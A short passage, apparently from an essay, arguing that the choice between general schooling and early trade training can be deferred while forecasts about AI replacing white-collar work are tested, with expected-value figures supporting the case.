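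The table also makes the choice look more final than it is. A child who starts school in 2026 doesn't have to choose a trade until about 2037, when it will be much clearer which future is coming. With odds of 40, 40 and 20 percent, someone who knew the future and chose accordingly would average 82 points, 8 more than general schooling alone. A student with a general education can still gain some of those 8 points by switching to an apprenticeship at 16, whereas one who started a trade early would find it harder to go back and learn algebra.

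Schools lose little by waiting to see whether the most alarming forecasts come true, because those forecasts will be tested soonest. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, this year's kindergartners will have missed nothing by spending the time until then learning to read.
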